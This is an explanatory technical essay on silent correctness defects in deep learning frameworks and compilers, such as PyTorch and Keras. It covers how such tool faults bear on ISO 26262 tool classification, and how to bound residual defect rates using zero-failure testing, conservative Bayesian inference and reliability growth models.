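# Estimating residual silent-defect rates in deep learning tools for safety arguments

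## Silent defects in deep learning tools and how safety standards classify tools

Deep learning tools are programs that turn training data and a description of a neural network into a working model. The best known are frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which engineers use to assemble, train and save networks. Compilers rewrite a network's calculations to run faster, and numerical libraries and runtimes carry them out on a particular chip. All of these programs contain faults. Many faults stop the program or print an error message, and the engineer loses only time. A silent defect is a fault that makes a tool's result wrong without a crash, error message or warning. The engineer receives a model that looks finished but differs from the one the code describes.

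This matters most when the model has a safety function, for example in a car. The manufacturer must then argue that the model is safe, and that argument depends on tools somebody else wrote.

### From training code to deployed model

A supplier might train a network to find lane markings in camera images. Its engineers write Python code that specifies the network's layers, the data, the loss (a number that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones) and the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights, the network's internal numbers, after each step). When the framework runs this code, it passes a batch of images through the network, computes the loss, works backwards to find how the loss would change with each weight (the gradients), and passes the gradients to the optimizer.

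Switching on PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, puts more software between the engineers' code and the chip. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, describe three stages. First, TorchDynamo analyses the Python bytecode and extracts the network's operations into a graph. TorchInductor then optimizes the graph, for instance by fusing several operations into one, and translates it into lower-level code, which is Triton for GPUs and C++ for CPUs. Finally, conventional compilers produce the machine code. As ezyang (2025) explains in a blog post, compilation starts only when the program first calls the function, so the supplier has no compiled program to review before the first run.

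The libraries for matrix arithmetic sit below the compiler, as do the libraries that add up gradients across many GPUs in large jobs. After training, the framework writes the weights to a checkpoint file. A converter turns the checkpoint into the format that the car's runtime reads, often using another compiler for the car's chip.

A silent defect can enter at any of these points. Amazon's engineers found examples at most of them when they checked how three training frameworks handled five newly released language models. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 61 problems from September and October 2026, 32 of them silent. In one silent defect, which affected the data, the framework left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so the model never learned to stop. Another occurred during loading, when a conversion routine transposed one weight matrix in each of a model's 32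 experts (sub-networks that share the work of a layer). Because the matrices were square, shape checks could not catch the error. Training began at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48, and the loss then fell, as it does in a normal run.

Other faults arose in the middle of training. When one job split a model's layers across eight GPUs, some weights received eight times their proper gradient because the software summed gradients it had already summed. In another job, the optimizer stored weights at such low precision that 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old value. At export, two frameworks left out one of a trained model's tables. Of the 61 causes, 27 lay in a framework's dependencies rather than its own code. A safety argument that lists only "PyTorch" and a version number therefore leaves out many places where a fault could be.

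Smaller collections support the same conclusion. *torchtest2* (2026) presents a tool that inspects a PyTorch model before training. Such an inspection could not detect 15 of the 18 silent training errors that an earlier project had published, including data loss in transfers between GPUs and compiler bugs. Some of the 18 were user mistakes rather than tool defects. *TTrace* (2025) is more directly relevant. It reproduces 11 silent bugs from the issue pages of Megatron-LM and TransformerEngine, two libraries for training large models on many GPUs, and reports three more that NVIDIA confirmed. In some of these bugs, a missing communication step left each GPU with only part of a sum.

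### Defect, activation and failure

A defect is in the tool's code whether or not anyone runs that code. A project activates the defect when it uses the tool in a way that makes the defect produce a wrong value. A failure occurs when that value changes something the project relies on. People who discuss tool risk often fail to distinguish defects, activations and failures, which leads to wrong estimates.

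A small bug in Keras, the high-level interface to TensorFlow, shows the difference. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, document how Keras averaged the loss over batches without allowing for a smaller last batch. Take three samples and a batch size of two. If the first batch has a mean loss of 10 and the second, with one sample, a loss of 9, Keras reported

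(10 + 9) / 2 = 9.5

where the correct mean is

(10 × 2 + 9 × 1) / 3 ≈ 9.67.

With a batch size of one or three, the batches are equal in size, so the defect is present but inactive and the reported figure is correct. With a batch size of two, the defect is active and the figure is wrong, but the weights are still correct because Keras did not use the figure to compute gradients. The bug would do harm only if the engineers based a decision on that figure, such as which saved version of the model to ship.

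How often a defect matters therefore depends on how people use the tool. The operational profile is the distribution of models, settings, data and hardware they use it with. For example, a defect triggered only by an uneven last batch may appear often under one profile and never under another.

Finding silent defects requires an oracle, a way to decide whether an output is correct. Nobody knows in advance what the weights of a lane-detection network should be, so testers look for substitutes for a known correct answer. Wen and colleagues compare each part of a training run with a reference that the code under test did not produce, such as the original release's files or a recomputation at higher precision. They had no independent implementation of one model's layers, so they did not judge whether those layers were correct.

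A fuzzer is a program that automatically generates many test inputs and checks for wrong behaviour. In this field the inputs are typically small networks or calls to library functions. A fuzzer can easily detect a crash, but it needs an oracle to detect a silent defect. Differential testing provides one by running the same computation in two ways and treating disagreement as a sign of a defect. The two ways may be two frameworks, two versions of one framework, or the compiled and uncompiled forms of the same model. Small disagreements are normal because different orders of arithmetic round differently, so the tester has to choose a tolerance, and the test misses defects whose effects fall within it. It also misses defects common to both sides. Tambon and colleagues note that comparing versions of one framework avoids the inconsistencies between frameworks but misses any bug present in every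 version compared.

### Silent bugs that users reported in Keras

The same work was the first empirical study of silent bugs in TensorFlow, and later studies have used its method. It examined the 1,168 closed issues that TensorFlow's developers had labelled both as bugs and as belonging to Keras. Three researchers independently read every issue and checked whether the developers had acknowledged a real bug, whether someone could reproduce it, whether the program kept running, and whether a later version fixed it.

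All three reviewers accepted 57 issues, and discussion added another 26 that two of the three had agreed on. Removing six of these 83 as duplicates, user mistakes or unresolved cases left 77.

The researchers graded each bug by how far its effect reached into the user's model:

| Level | What the bug affects | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The user interface | A progress bar that floods the screen |
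| 2 | Information about the model | The wrongly averaged loss |
| 3 | The model's operation, with little or no change in its outputs | A change of learning rate that the optimizer ignores |
| 4 | The model's results | Weights that change when a user saves and reloads the model |

In the level 4 example, a user trained a toy model to 100% accuracy, saved it, reloaded it immediately and measured 50%, with no warning. Wrong calculations were the largest group, at 29.9% of the 77 bugs. Thirteen of them reached level 4, and so did six of the bugs in saving and reloading.

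The collection includes only bugs that a user noticed, a developer confirmed and a later version fixed. It therefore excludes the defects that would worry a safety engineer most, those that nobody has noticed, so the 6.6% obtained by dividing 77 by 1,168 is not a silent-defect rate. Some of the 77 also don't fit the stricter meaning of a wrong result. Fifteen concerned displayed messages, 13 of them at the lowest level, and four only wasted time or memory.

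The study also includes a survey of 103 developers, 72.8% of whom thought silent bugs were a bigger problem than ordinary ones. The kinds of bug they said they had met most often tended, if anything, to be the rarer ones in the issue tracker (the rank correlation between the two frequencies was −0.24). One respondent wrote of wrong parameter settings, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway".

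These findings all come from one interface of one framework, several years ago, so the counts should not be carried over to current tools. Silent defects also occur outside Keras. Wen and colleagues cite a later study which found that 24.3% of 1,000 fixed bugs in four frameworks gave incorrect results without a crash.

### The OLMo training run

The Keras examples are mostly a few lines long, so they don't show whether silent defects affect serious projects. According to Li and colleagues, a correctness bug in torch.compile kept an OLMo model from converging on a good solution during training, and its performance dropped sharply. OLMo is a family of openly released language models from the Allen Institute for AI.

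Li and colleagues cite an issue on PyTorch's public tracker titled "OLMo in-loop evals change with torch.compile() in 2.7.0". In-loop evaluations are tests that a team runs on a model while it is still training. The title establishes that the compiler altered the measured results of a real language model, but only Li and colleagues' description supports the stronger claim that the training itself failed. Either way, the compiler gave a wrong answer without an error, in a released version of the most important tool of its kind. The title also suggests that someone noticed the change by comparing the results with those from another version or from the uncompiled model. A team that had run only the compiled model on 2.7.0 would have had no such comparison.

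PyTorch's maintainers treat such cases as critical. Their call for fixes for patch release 2.7.1 listed "silent correctness" first among critical problems, ahead of crashes (PyTorch, 2025). Li and colleagues, who later studied 116 correctness bugs in the compiler, attribute 57 of 296 high-priority PyTorch issues over one year to this cause.

### Tools in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. For the lane-detection network, the top claim might be that perception errors will not make the car leave its lane more often than some agreed limit. Narrower claims support it, covering the training data, the network's accuracy and how the car responds when the network's confidence is low, and each is backed by test results or analyses. Another supporting claim, which is easy to leave unstated,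 is that the training software did what the training code told it to do.

ISO 26262 is the relevant standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) pointed out that its creators did not have neural networks in mind. However, Clause 11 of Part 8 deals with confidence in software tools in general, and a training framework is a software tool whose output ends up in the car.

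The clause starts with planning. Bagnara's *The Qualification of Software Tools* says a team must determine the tool's identity, configuration, use case and execution environment, the highest safety integrity level involved (the standard's grade for how much rigour a hazard demands), and the qualification methods. For a framework this is already laborious, because identity has to include the versions of the dependencies, and configuration has to include whether the compiler is on and at what numerical precision the model trains.

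Two ratings follow. Tool impact (TI) concerns whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product, or fail to detect one. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* gives the rule: TI1 applies if the team can argue that no such possibility exists, and TI2 in all other cases. Tool error detection (TD) rates the confidence that something will prevent or detect the malfunction and its wrong output. TD1 stands for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for everything else. The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL), in a table that Reactive Systems' *Tool Classification* sets out:

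| Tool impact | Tool error detection | Tool confidence level | Must the team qualify the tool? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TI1 | Any | TCL1 | No |
| TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 | No |
| TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 | Yes |
| TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 | Yes |

A TCL is the confidence that the project needs to have in the tool, so a TCL3 tool is one that needs the most proof. The names lead many readers to take a high level as a mark of quality. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019) makes this mistake. It describes a framework for managing machine learning projects that can "achieve TCL2" through a good development process, thousands of installations and extensive tests. These are reasons to trust a tool, so they belong to qualification, the separate step in which a team justifies its use of a TCL2 or TCL3 tool. They do not show that anyone would catch the tool's errors in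 a particular project. A project also does not have to get every tool down to TCL1, and Semiconductor Engineering's *For SoC ISO 26262 compliance should all EDA tools be TCL1* sets out to correct the belief that chip design tools must all reach that level.

Applying the table to the lane-detection project's framework starts with its impact, which is TI2, as it is for most tools. The framework computes the weights that go into the car, and a fault like the transposed matrices in Amazon's tests would put an error directly into those weights.

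Error detection is much harder to settle. The supplier might argue for TD1 because its engineers watch the loss during training and measure accuracy on images that the network has not seen. Watching the loss is weak evidence, since at least 16 of the 32 silent problems in Amazon's tests were in runs that passed every check on whether training was stable over the whole run. Accuracy on unseen images is better evidence, and would have exposed the Keras model that fell from 100% to 50%. But a defect that lowers accuracy by two points, or makes the network worse only on wet roads at night, may go unnoticed. The supplier does not know what a correctly trained network would have scored, so a slightly low score looks like an ordinary result. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* takes the pessimistic view that errors introduced by frameworks are hard to detect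 by other means, and warns that a project may end up with several complex tools at TCL2 or TCL3.

A framework can also malfunction in many ways, and the worst malfunction can determine its class. Reactive Systems assessed the possible malfunctions of its own product, Reactis, one by one. For most uses it found at least one error rated TD3, so it classified the tool as TCL3 in general. A supplier that did the same for a framework would have to consider wrong gradients, lost optimizer updates, damaged checkpoints and faulty compiled code, and show which later check would catch each one. The results would apply only to that project because, as Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA support for ISO 26262 tool qualification* notes, all three ratings depend on how the project uses the tool.

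The framework's class, and with it whether the framework must be qualified, thus depends on whether confidence in detection is rated high, medium or lower. The definitions give no figures for these levels, so two competent assessors could disagree about the same test results. The rating implies a probability that a silent defect in the framework will get past every later check and reach the released model. The supplier has not had to state that probability, and it is unclear whether anyone can estimate it.

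## Deciding which probability to bound

Before stating this probability, a supplier must define the event it refers to. Engineers use "defect rate" for at least three quantities: the number of defects per thousand lines of code, the share of runs in which a tool fails, and the chance that a tool defect has corrupted a particular released model. A safety argument needs the third, and neither of the others is a good substitute.

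A count of defects doesn't show how often each one does harm, which varies enormously. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Fixing all of those faults would cut the count by a third, but hardly any user would notice. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) reproduces measurements from an experiment that removed a program's bugs one at a time. The third fix cut the chance of failure per input from about 0.11 to 0.0026, while the fourth cut it only to 0.0021.

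The failure rate per run is more relevant to the argument because it reflects how people use the tool. But many failures are harmless, like the wrongly averaged loss in Keras, which left the weights correct. The rate also averages over all users' runs, including experiments that nobody ships, whereas the supplier's argument concerns one lane-detection network that will soon go into every car of a series.

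### Trigger, effect and escape

The chance that a silent defect has corrupted that network is a product of three factors:

P(corrupted model released) = P(trigger) × P(effect | trigger) × P(escape | trigger and effect)

The vertical bar means "given". The trigger probability is the chance that the project's use of the tool activates a silent defect. The effect probability is the chance that an activated defect changes the model enough to matter for safety, and the escape probability is the chance that no later check notices a change that matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all projects like the supplier's activate a silent defect, that one activation in ten matters for safety, and that later checks miss 2% of the changes that matter. Then

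0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001,

or one corrupted release in a thousand such projects.

A trigger probability of a half may be too low for a new architecture. Amazon's engineers met so many silent problems when they tried new language models that the figure may be close to one. A project can accept that if its checks are good enough. If several defects could be active, the supplier can calculate the product for each and add them to get an upper limit on the total.

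The escape probability refers only to changes that matter for safety, so a team that measures its checks on other errors will get the wrong figure. Suppose 80% of the harmful changes are gross, such as a network no longer finding lane markings at all, and the checks miss 1% of these. The other 20% are subtle, such as a loss of accuracy on wet roads at night, and the checks miss 60% of them. The escape probability is then 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.128. A team that tried its checks only on gross errors would have used 0.01, about a thirteenth of the true value. A single defect can also raise two factors together. If the same faulty routine prepares both the training images and the test images, the fault that damages the network may also make it score well on the test.

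### One defect, a whole fleet

Reliability engineers call failures caused by design faults "systematic" to distinguish them from the random failures of ageing hardware. *Software Reliability and Dependability* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2000) explains that the word means only that if a program fails once on a particular combination of input, internal state and timing, it will always fail on that combination until someone removes the fault.

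A training tool will usually reproduce the same defect when run with the same code and settings. The conversion routine that transposed weight matrices in Amazon's tests would have done so every time anyone loaded that model. Retraining the network and getting a similar score is therefore weak evidence that the tool worked.

Every car runs a copy of the same network, so a silent defect in it affects the whole fleet. Suppose that a hardware part has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing during a car's life and that the manufacturer sells 100,000 cars. About 100 parts will fail, at different times, and the first few failures will serve as a warning. If there is instead a one-in-a-thousand chance that a silent defect has corrupted the network, the expected number of affected cars is also 100, but the actual number will be either zero or 100,000.

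### Whether a software fault can have a probability

Some engineers object to estimating a failure probability for software at all, because a program either contains a given fault or does not, and no part of it wears out. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, remark that colleagues who ask for the reliability of a software component are dissatisfied with the answer that it is either one or zero. Schäbe and Braband (2015) write in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* that "software does not fail, only physical systems can fail".

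Schäbe and Braband nevertheless derive a failure rate. They treat software as a fixed rule that turns a history of inputs into an output, and divide all possible histories into those that give a correct output and a much smaller set that do not. The environment supplies the inputs at random, so the system running the software enters the incorrect set at random moments. If faults act independently, each one is rare, and the environment does not change, the failures approximate a Poisson process, arriving independently at a constant average rate. Their slogan is therefore about what fails, and is compatible with assigning probabilities to failures.

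Littlewood and others attribute the uncertainty to two sources. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2000 that engineers can't predict all of a program's future inputs and don't know its remaining faults. If they knew which untried inputs would fail, they would fix the faults responsible. Butler and Finelli, who are deeply sceptical about measuring software reliability, also accept this account.

Daniels and Tudor's better objection is that real programs break the assumptions behind the statistics. They describe a program whose 16-bit counter overflows, so that it works 65,535 times and then fails. Another program mishandles leap days. If started on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure and then failed on 29 February 2020. In *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, Ladkin (2022) replies that neither example defines a trial. A trial needs a known starting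 state, an input and an outcome, and earlier trials must not influence it. Resetting the memory before each trial prevents the counter from carrying over. The date is an input, and since no run had included a leap day, the record gave no grounds for confidence that the program would handle one correctly.

Ladkin's argument is stronger, but its conditions are demanding, and he agrees with Daniels and Tudor that engineers cannot simply take a number from a standard's table. For a training tool, a reasonable trial is one complete use. It starts from a clean installation, uses a given model, settings, data and hardware, and ends with a finished model that someone judges correct or incorrect. Leftover compiled code or an old checkpoint can carry a fault from one use to the next, so that the trials are no longer independent.

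The probability then describes uses drawn at random from an operational profile. Once the supplier has fixed its code, data and settings, they either trigger a defect or they don't, and the probability measures only the supplier's uncertainty about which. A frequency from other projects is a fair guide if this project could have been one of them. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the past and future distributions of inputs be identical, since a single new input can cause a failure. Similarly, a thousand networks without an unusual layer provide little evidence about a lane-detection network that has one.

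### The hardware target of 10⁻⁸ per hour

An hourly failure rate, such as the hardware target in ISO 26262, is the wrong unit for a training framework. At ASIL D, the strictest of the standard's four automotive safety integrity levels, random hardware failures should violate a safety goal less than once in 10⁸ hours of operation. That target is for parts that fail while the car is being driven, whereas a training framework is used months earlier and is not in the car.

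A supplier could try to convert the probability that the tool corrupted the network into an hourly rate of dangerous errors. If a corrupted network would make a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours of driving, a 10⁻⁵ chance of corruption multiplied by 10⁻³ errors per hour gives 10⁻⁸ per hour. But no car would experience that rate, because either the tool has done no damage or every car in the fleet makes dangerous errors 100,000 times as often as the target allows.

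Following a strict development process also does not establish a failure rate. The aviation software standard DO-178C, quoted by Daniels and Tudor, states that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that because good practice aims to avoid and remove faults, it is evidence that the software may have none, but not direct evidence that faulty software fails less often than a particular rate.

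### What a clean record can show

The simplest statistical claim starts from a record with no failures. Let p be the chance that one use of the tool, drawn from the operational profile, produces a change that matters for safety. In terms of the formula above, p is the trigger probability multiplied by the effect probability. If n uses are independent, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that would still give a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

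(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If p were any larger, a clean record would have been less than 5% likely, so the team can reject larger values at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6. A bound of 10⁻³ therefore requires 3,000 clean uses at 95% confidence or 4,600 at 99%, the same figures Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate.

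These have to be 3,000 separate draws from the profile. A supplier that retrains one network every night for eight years has nearly 3,000 runs, but those runs may amount to little more than one trial because tool defects are systematic.

Ladkin and Littlewood add a condition that silent defects break almost by definition: someone must detect and record every failure. Suppose instead that the people who kept the record would have noticed only a fraction d of the failures. The chance of a failure that somebody notices is then p × d per use, and the bound becomes

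p ≈ 3/(n·d).

| Fraction of failures noticed (d) | Clean uses needed for a bound of 10⁻³ | Bound after 3,000 clean uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 6,000 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 30,000 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 300,000 | 0.1 |

With 100 clean uses and d = 0.01 the formula gives 3, which as a bound on a probability is no information at all.

The value of d has to apply to the failures that matter, and the team should estimate it cautiously. If an experiment puts d above some value at 95% confidence, the joint confidence in that result and the zero-failure bound is only 90%. If the new project uses the same checks as the projects in the record, weak checks raise the bound for two reasons: they may have missed failures in the record, and they may miss failures in the new project. The escape probability is then 1 − d, and the bound on the probability of a corrupted release is 3(1 −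 d)/(n·d). After 3,000 clean uses, this bound is about 0.0001 if the checks notice 90% of failures and about 0.1 if they notice 1%.

Testing time depends on the tool. If one training run takes two days, 3,000 runs take about 16 machine-years and 300,000 take over 1,600. A compiler is faster to test. If it takes a minute to compile a small network and compare its outputs with those of the uncompiled version, 300,000 tests take 208 days on one machine. But these tests only bound the chance of failure on similar small networks, which may be a poor guide to the chance of failure on the supplier's own networks.

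### Why testing cannot show very low rates

Butler and Finelli calculated how long such testing would take for flight controls. A 10⁻⁹ chance of failure in a ten-hour mission corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. On average, a single copy would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 copies tested in parallel would run for 114 years before the first failure. Growth models, which extrapolate from past bug fixes, did not shorten the testing time enough to help.

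Butler and Finelli did find an exception for systems that receive few inputs, if testers can run through those inputs quickly. At a tenth of a second per test, testing a system that receives one input a month would take 16 days instead of a million years. A training tool also has few "demands", perhaps one per released model. But Butler and Finelli point out that systems that receive inputs rarely usually take longer to process each one, as training does, and that checking whether an answer is correct often takes longer than computing it.

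Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993 by another route. They considered an observer with no prior opinion who watches a program run for a time t₀ without failure. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failure is then

t₀/(t₀ + t),

which is one half when t equals t₀. An observer who wants even odds of 10⁹ further hours must first watch 10⁹ hours. Someone who needs 10⁶ hours and can test for only 10³ has to believe in the 10⁶ almost completely beforehand. They applied similar reasoning to development methods. After n successes in n projects, the expected chance that the next will succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). A supplier with ten sound networks behind it, and no other evidence, should still allow a one-in-twelve chance that the eleventh is bad.

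In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence anyone can collect. They denied that the 1993 paper set a fixed limit of around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, as readers have often assumed. Faster computers had already made far longer tests possible, they wrote, which made other doubts more important, such as whether the oracle was trustworthy. Deep learning tools are in the same position. A bound of 10⁻³ per project is modest by aviation standards, but it is hard to find enough distinct uses whose results someone can judge.

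### Conservative Bayesian inference

Since testing alone leaves such wide bounds, an assessor will want to use other evidence, which Bayesian inference allows. It starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the assessor believes about p before the tests. It then weights each value of p by how probable that value makes the test results, which gives the posterior. But a prior covers infinitely many values, and no assessor has grounds for an opinion on each, so a curve chosen for convenience includes beliefs that the assessor does not hold.

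Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only a few beliefs. It then considers every prior that agrees with them and reports the one that supports the claim least. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, review the basic case. The assessor wants to claim that p is at most b, and before testing has confidence θ that the developers met a stricter goal ε. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, the value in the good range that makes a clean record least likely. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above b, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as possible. After n clean uses, the confidence that p is at most b is at least

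θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Suppose b = 10⁻³ and ε = 10⁻⁴. An assessor who starts with 50% confidence in the goal needs about 3,270 clean uses to reach 95% confidence in the claim. Starting from 90% takes only 830, and starting from 10% takes 5,710. An assessor who starts from zero never reaches 95%. If people would notice only 1% of failures, the required numbers of uses grow about a hundredfold. The method still needs a prior opinion, but it reduces that opinion to one figure that a reviewer can challenge. That figure may be hard to defend for a large open-source framework whose developers never set a numerical goal.

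Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved a more general version of the problem, in which the assessor divides the possible values of p into several ranges and gives a probability for each. The claim to be supported is that the software will handle the next m demands without failure. They compared the worst case with an ordinary calculation from a uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The conservative assessor kept the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges, but assumed nothing about how p is distributed within each range. The table shows how many demands it takes to be 99% confident that the software will handle the next 46 without failure.

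| Failures seen | Uniform prior | Conservative, depending on the ranges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4,602 | 39,294 to 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 to 62,567 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 to 86,230 |

For claims about the next 500 or 1,000 demands, chosen so that the uniform prior again required 4,602, the conservative figure rose as high as 51,882. Both assessors agree on the probability of every range, so the roughly tenfold difference comes from what the smooth curve assumes about how probability is spread within each range.

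A failure can also make the claim impossible to support. With only two ranges, a single failure reduces the conservative confidence to zero, however many successes surround it. With three, whether the claim can still be supported depends on where the top range begins. The worst prior can place the lowest range's entire share of probability at p = 0, where the observed failure would have been impossible, so that range no longer supports the claim. No number of later successes can then support a p below the start of the top range. For the claim in the table, no amount of testing after a failure is enough if the top range begins above roughly 2 × 10⁻⁴.

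Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work by Littlewood and Wright which showed that, after a bug is fixed, it is more conservative to keep the failure in the record and assume the fix changed nothing than to start counting again from zero. This matters for tools that issue a new version every few weeks, since each release fixes known silent defects and may add others.

### When the tests are not independent

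All these calculations treat the tests as independent. Tests of deep learning tools often are not, because many share an architecture, a type of GPU or an oracle. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines how a little doubt about independence affects the conclusion. Its model has one extra parameter, the chance that a failure follows a failure. The tests are independent if this equals p. When it is close to one, successes and failures come in long runs, and a system with p just above 10⁻⁴ can pass every test with a probability of almost 0.9999, however many tests there are.

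They considered three assessors with initial confidence of 60%, 63% and 83% that p was below 10⁻⁴, and gave each a 5% suspicion that the tests were positively correlated. When the tests were assumed independent, confidence rose towards certainty as clean tests accumulated. The conservative confidence rose more slowly, peaked, and then fell towards zero. They proved that this always happens if the assessor allows any chance of positive correlation. Suspecting negative correlation, where a failure makes the next test more likely to pass, had no visible effect.

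A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a compiler is good, with p = 10⁻⁴. The assessor gives a 5% chance that it is bad, with p = 10⁻³, and that the tests can reveal its failures. The remaining 5% is the chance that it is bad and the oracle cannot detect the failures, perhaps because both sides of a differential test call the same faulty library. After about 2,200 clean tests, confidence that the compiler is good rises from 90% to 93%, because a bad compiler with detectable failures would probably have failed by then. After 30,000 clean tests, it drops to 47%, because even a good compiler should have failed about three times, and an oracle that cannot detect failures better explains why none were observed.

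Salako and Zhao give the same two possible explanations, tests that are too easy and an incorrect oracle. The fall to zero is a worst case over all the permitted priors and does not mean that testing makes a tool less safe. It also depends on the assumption that even the good tool sometimes fails. If the assessor in the example thought the good compiler had no relevant faults at all, confidence would level off at about 95%. That belief is hard to justify for a whole framework, though it may be reasonable for the few operations that one project uses. Salako and Zhao also found that in some cases a record with some failures supports more confidence than a perfect one, presumably because an isolated failure shows that the tests can fail. A supplier with 30,000 clean results would therefore do better to check whether its oracle can detect a wrong model than to run another 30,000 tests.

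## Fitting a reliability growth model to bug reports

Training tools rarely have long failure-free records, but they have plenty of defect reports. PyTorch's public tracker held 29,575 issues when Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected data for *Understanding Bugs in Multi-Language Deep Learning Frameworks*. A reliability growth model is a statistical model that uses the times of past fault discoveries to predict how many faults remain or how often the software will fail. Discoveries slow down as people find and fix faults, and the model bases its estimate on that slowdown.

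### Building the discovery series

The lane-detection supplier first has to decide which defects to count. Suppose it chooses silent defects in PyTorch's compiler. Identifying these from issue reports takes a lot of sorting. For their study of the compiler, Li and colleagues began with 2,542 closed issues from April 2023 to April 2025 that contained the term "torch.compile". They removed 581 feature requests and requests for help, 379 issues that did not concern a bug in the compiler, and 1,329 that described other kinds of bug, such as crashes. They also removed 93 that developers had not confirmed, 34 duplicates and 10 with no clear root cause. This left the 116 correctness bugs mentioned earlier, fewer than 5% of the original issues.

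Each defect then needs a date. The date of the first report is better than the date of the fix, which depends on how busy the developers were. Even with report dates, a series that contains only closed issues omits recent reports that have not yet been fixed. It therefore undercounts defects in the last months, and a growth model fitted to it will underestimate how many remain.

Bug collections that researchers made for other purposes may be unusable. For *An Empirical Study on Bugs Inside PyTorch*, Ho, Majdinasab and colleagues (2023) filtered 19,373 closed issues down to 2,205, sorted these by number of emoji reactions, and worked down the list until they had 200. This is a sensible way to find bugs that people care about, but a discovery series built from them would consist almost entirely of defects that many people had noticed.

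The supplier also needs a measure of exposure, meaning the amount of use that could have revealed a defect. The number of compilations or training runs would be ideal. Calendar time is a poor substitute when the number of users changes, because twice as many users will find the same defects in about half the time. Jones (2020) complains in a mailing-list post, *What do we know about software reliability?*, that most fault data include no measure of use. One exception is the data that Edward Adams of IBM published in 1984, which exist because IBM charged its customers by machine usage. PyTorch is free, so there are no billing records of how often people run it.

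### Two classic models

Jelinski and Moranda proposed one of the first growth models in the 1970s. It assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each causes failures at the same rate φ, and that programmers remove a fault as soon as it causes one. Before failure number i, i − 1 faults have gone, so the program fails at the rate

φ(N − i + 1).

Each repair lowers the rate by φ. The Goel–Okumoto model, from 1979, describes the same process as a smooth curve:

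m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

Here t is the exposure so far, m(t) is the expected number of faults found by then, a is the expected total number of faults, and b is the rate at which each fault is found. A fault remains hidden after exposure t with probability e^(−bt), so the expected number still hidden is a·e^(−bt), and the rate of new discoveries is a·b·e^(−bt).

Suppose the supplier has four years of reports (the figures are invented):

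| Year | New defects | Total found | m(t) for a = 120, b = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 47 | 47 | 47.2 |
| 2 | 29 | 76 | 75.9 |
| 3 | 17 | 93 | 93.2 |
| 4 | 11 | 104 | 103.8 |

*Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (Mičko, Chren and Rossi, 2022) recommends that the supplier check that discoveries are slowing down before it fits a curve. Laplace's trend test compares the average discovery date with the midpoint of the period. Here the average is about 1.4 years and the midpoint is two years. The test score is about −5, and chance alone would rarely produce a score below −2.

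In this series each year's count is roughly 0.61 times the one before. Since e^(−0.5) is also 0.61, b is 0.5 per year. If the decline continued forever, the counts would add up to 47/(1 − 0.61), so a is about 120. With real data, a computer searches for the a and b that bring the curve closest to the points or make the observed counts most probable.

After four years the expected number of remaining faults is 120 × e^(−2), or about 16, and faults are being discovered at a rate of 0.5 × 16 = 8 a year. The Jelinski–Moranda model with N = 120 and φ = 0.5 gives the same rate. Because the rate keeps falling, the supplier can expect about six discoveries in the fifth year. The expected number of remaining faults reaches one well into the tenth year.

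These figures are less exact than they look. If year 4 had brought 14 reports instead of 11, which is well within ordinary random variation, the best-fitting curve would imply about 22 remaining faults. With eight reports, it would imply about 12.

### Testing predictions on held-back data

A growth model should predict reports left out of the fit. The supplier could fit the curve to the first three years and compare its forecast for the fourth with the 11 reports that arrived. The model passes this test easily on the invented series because the series was generated from the model's formula.

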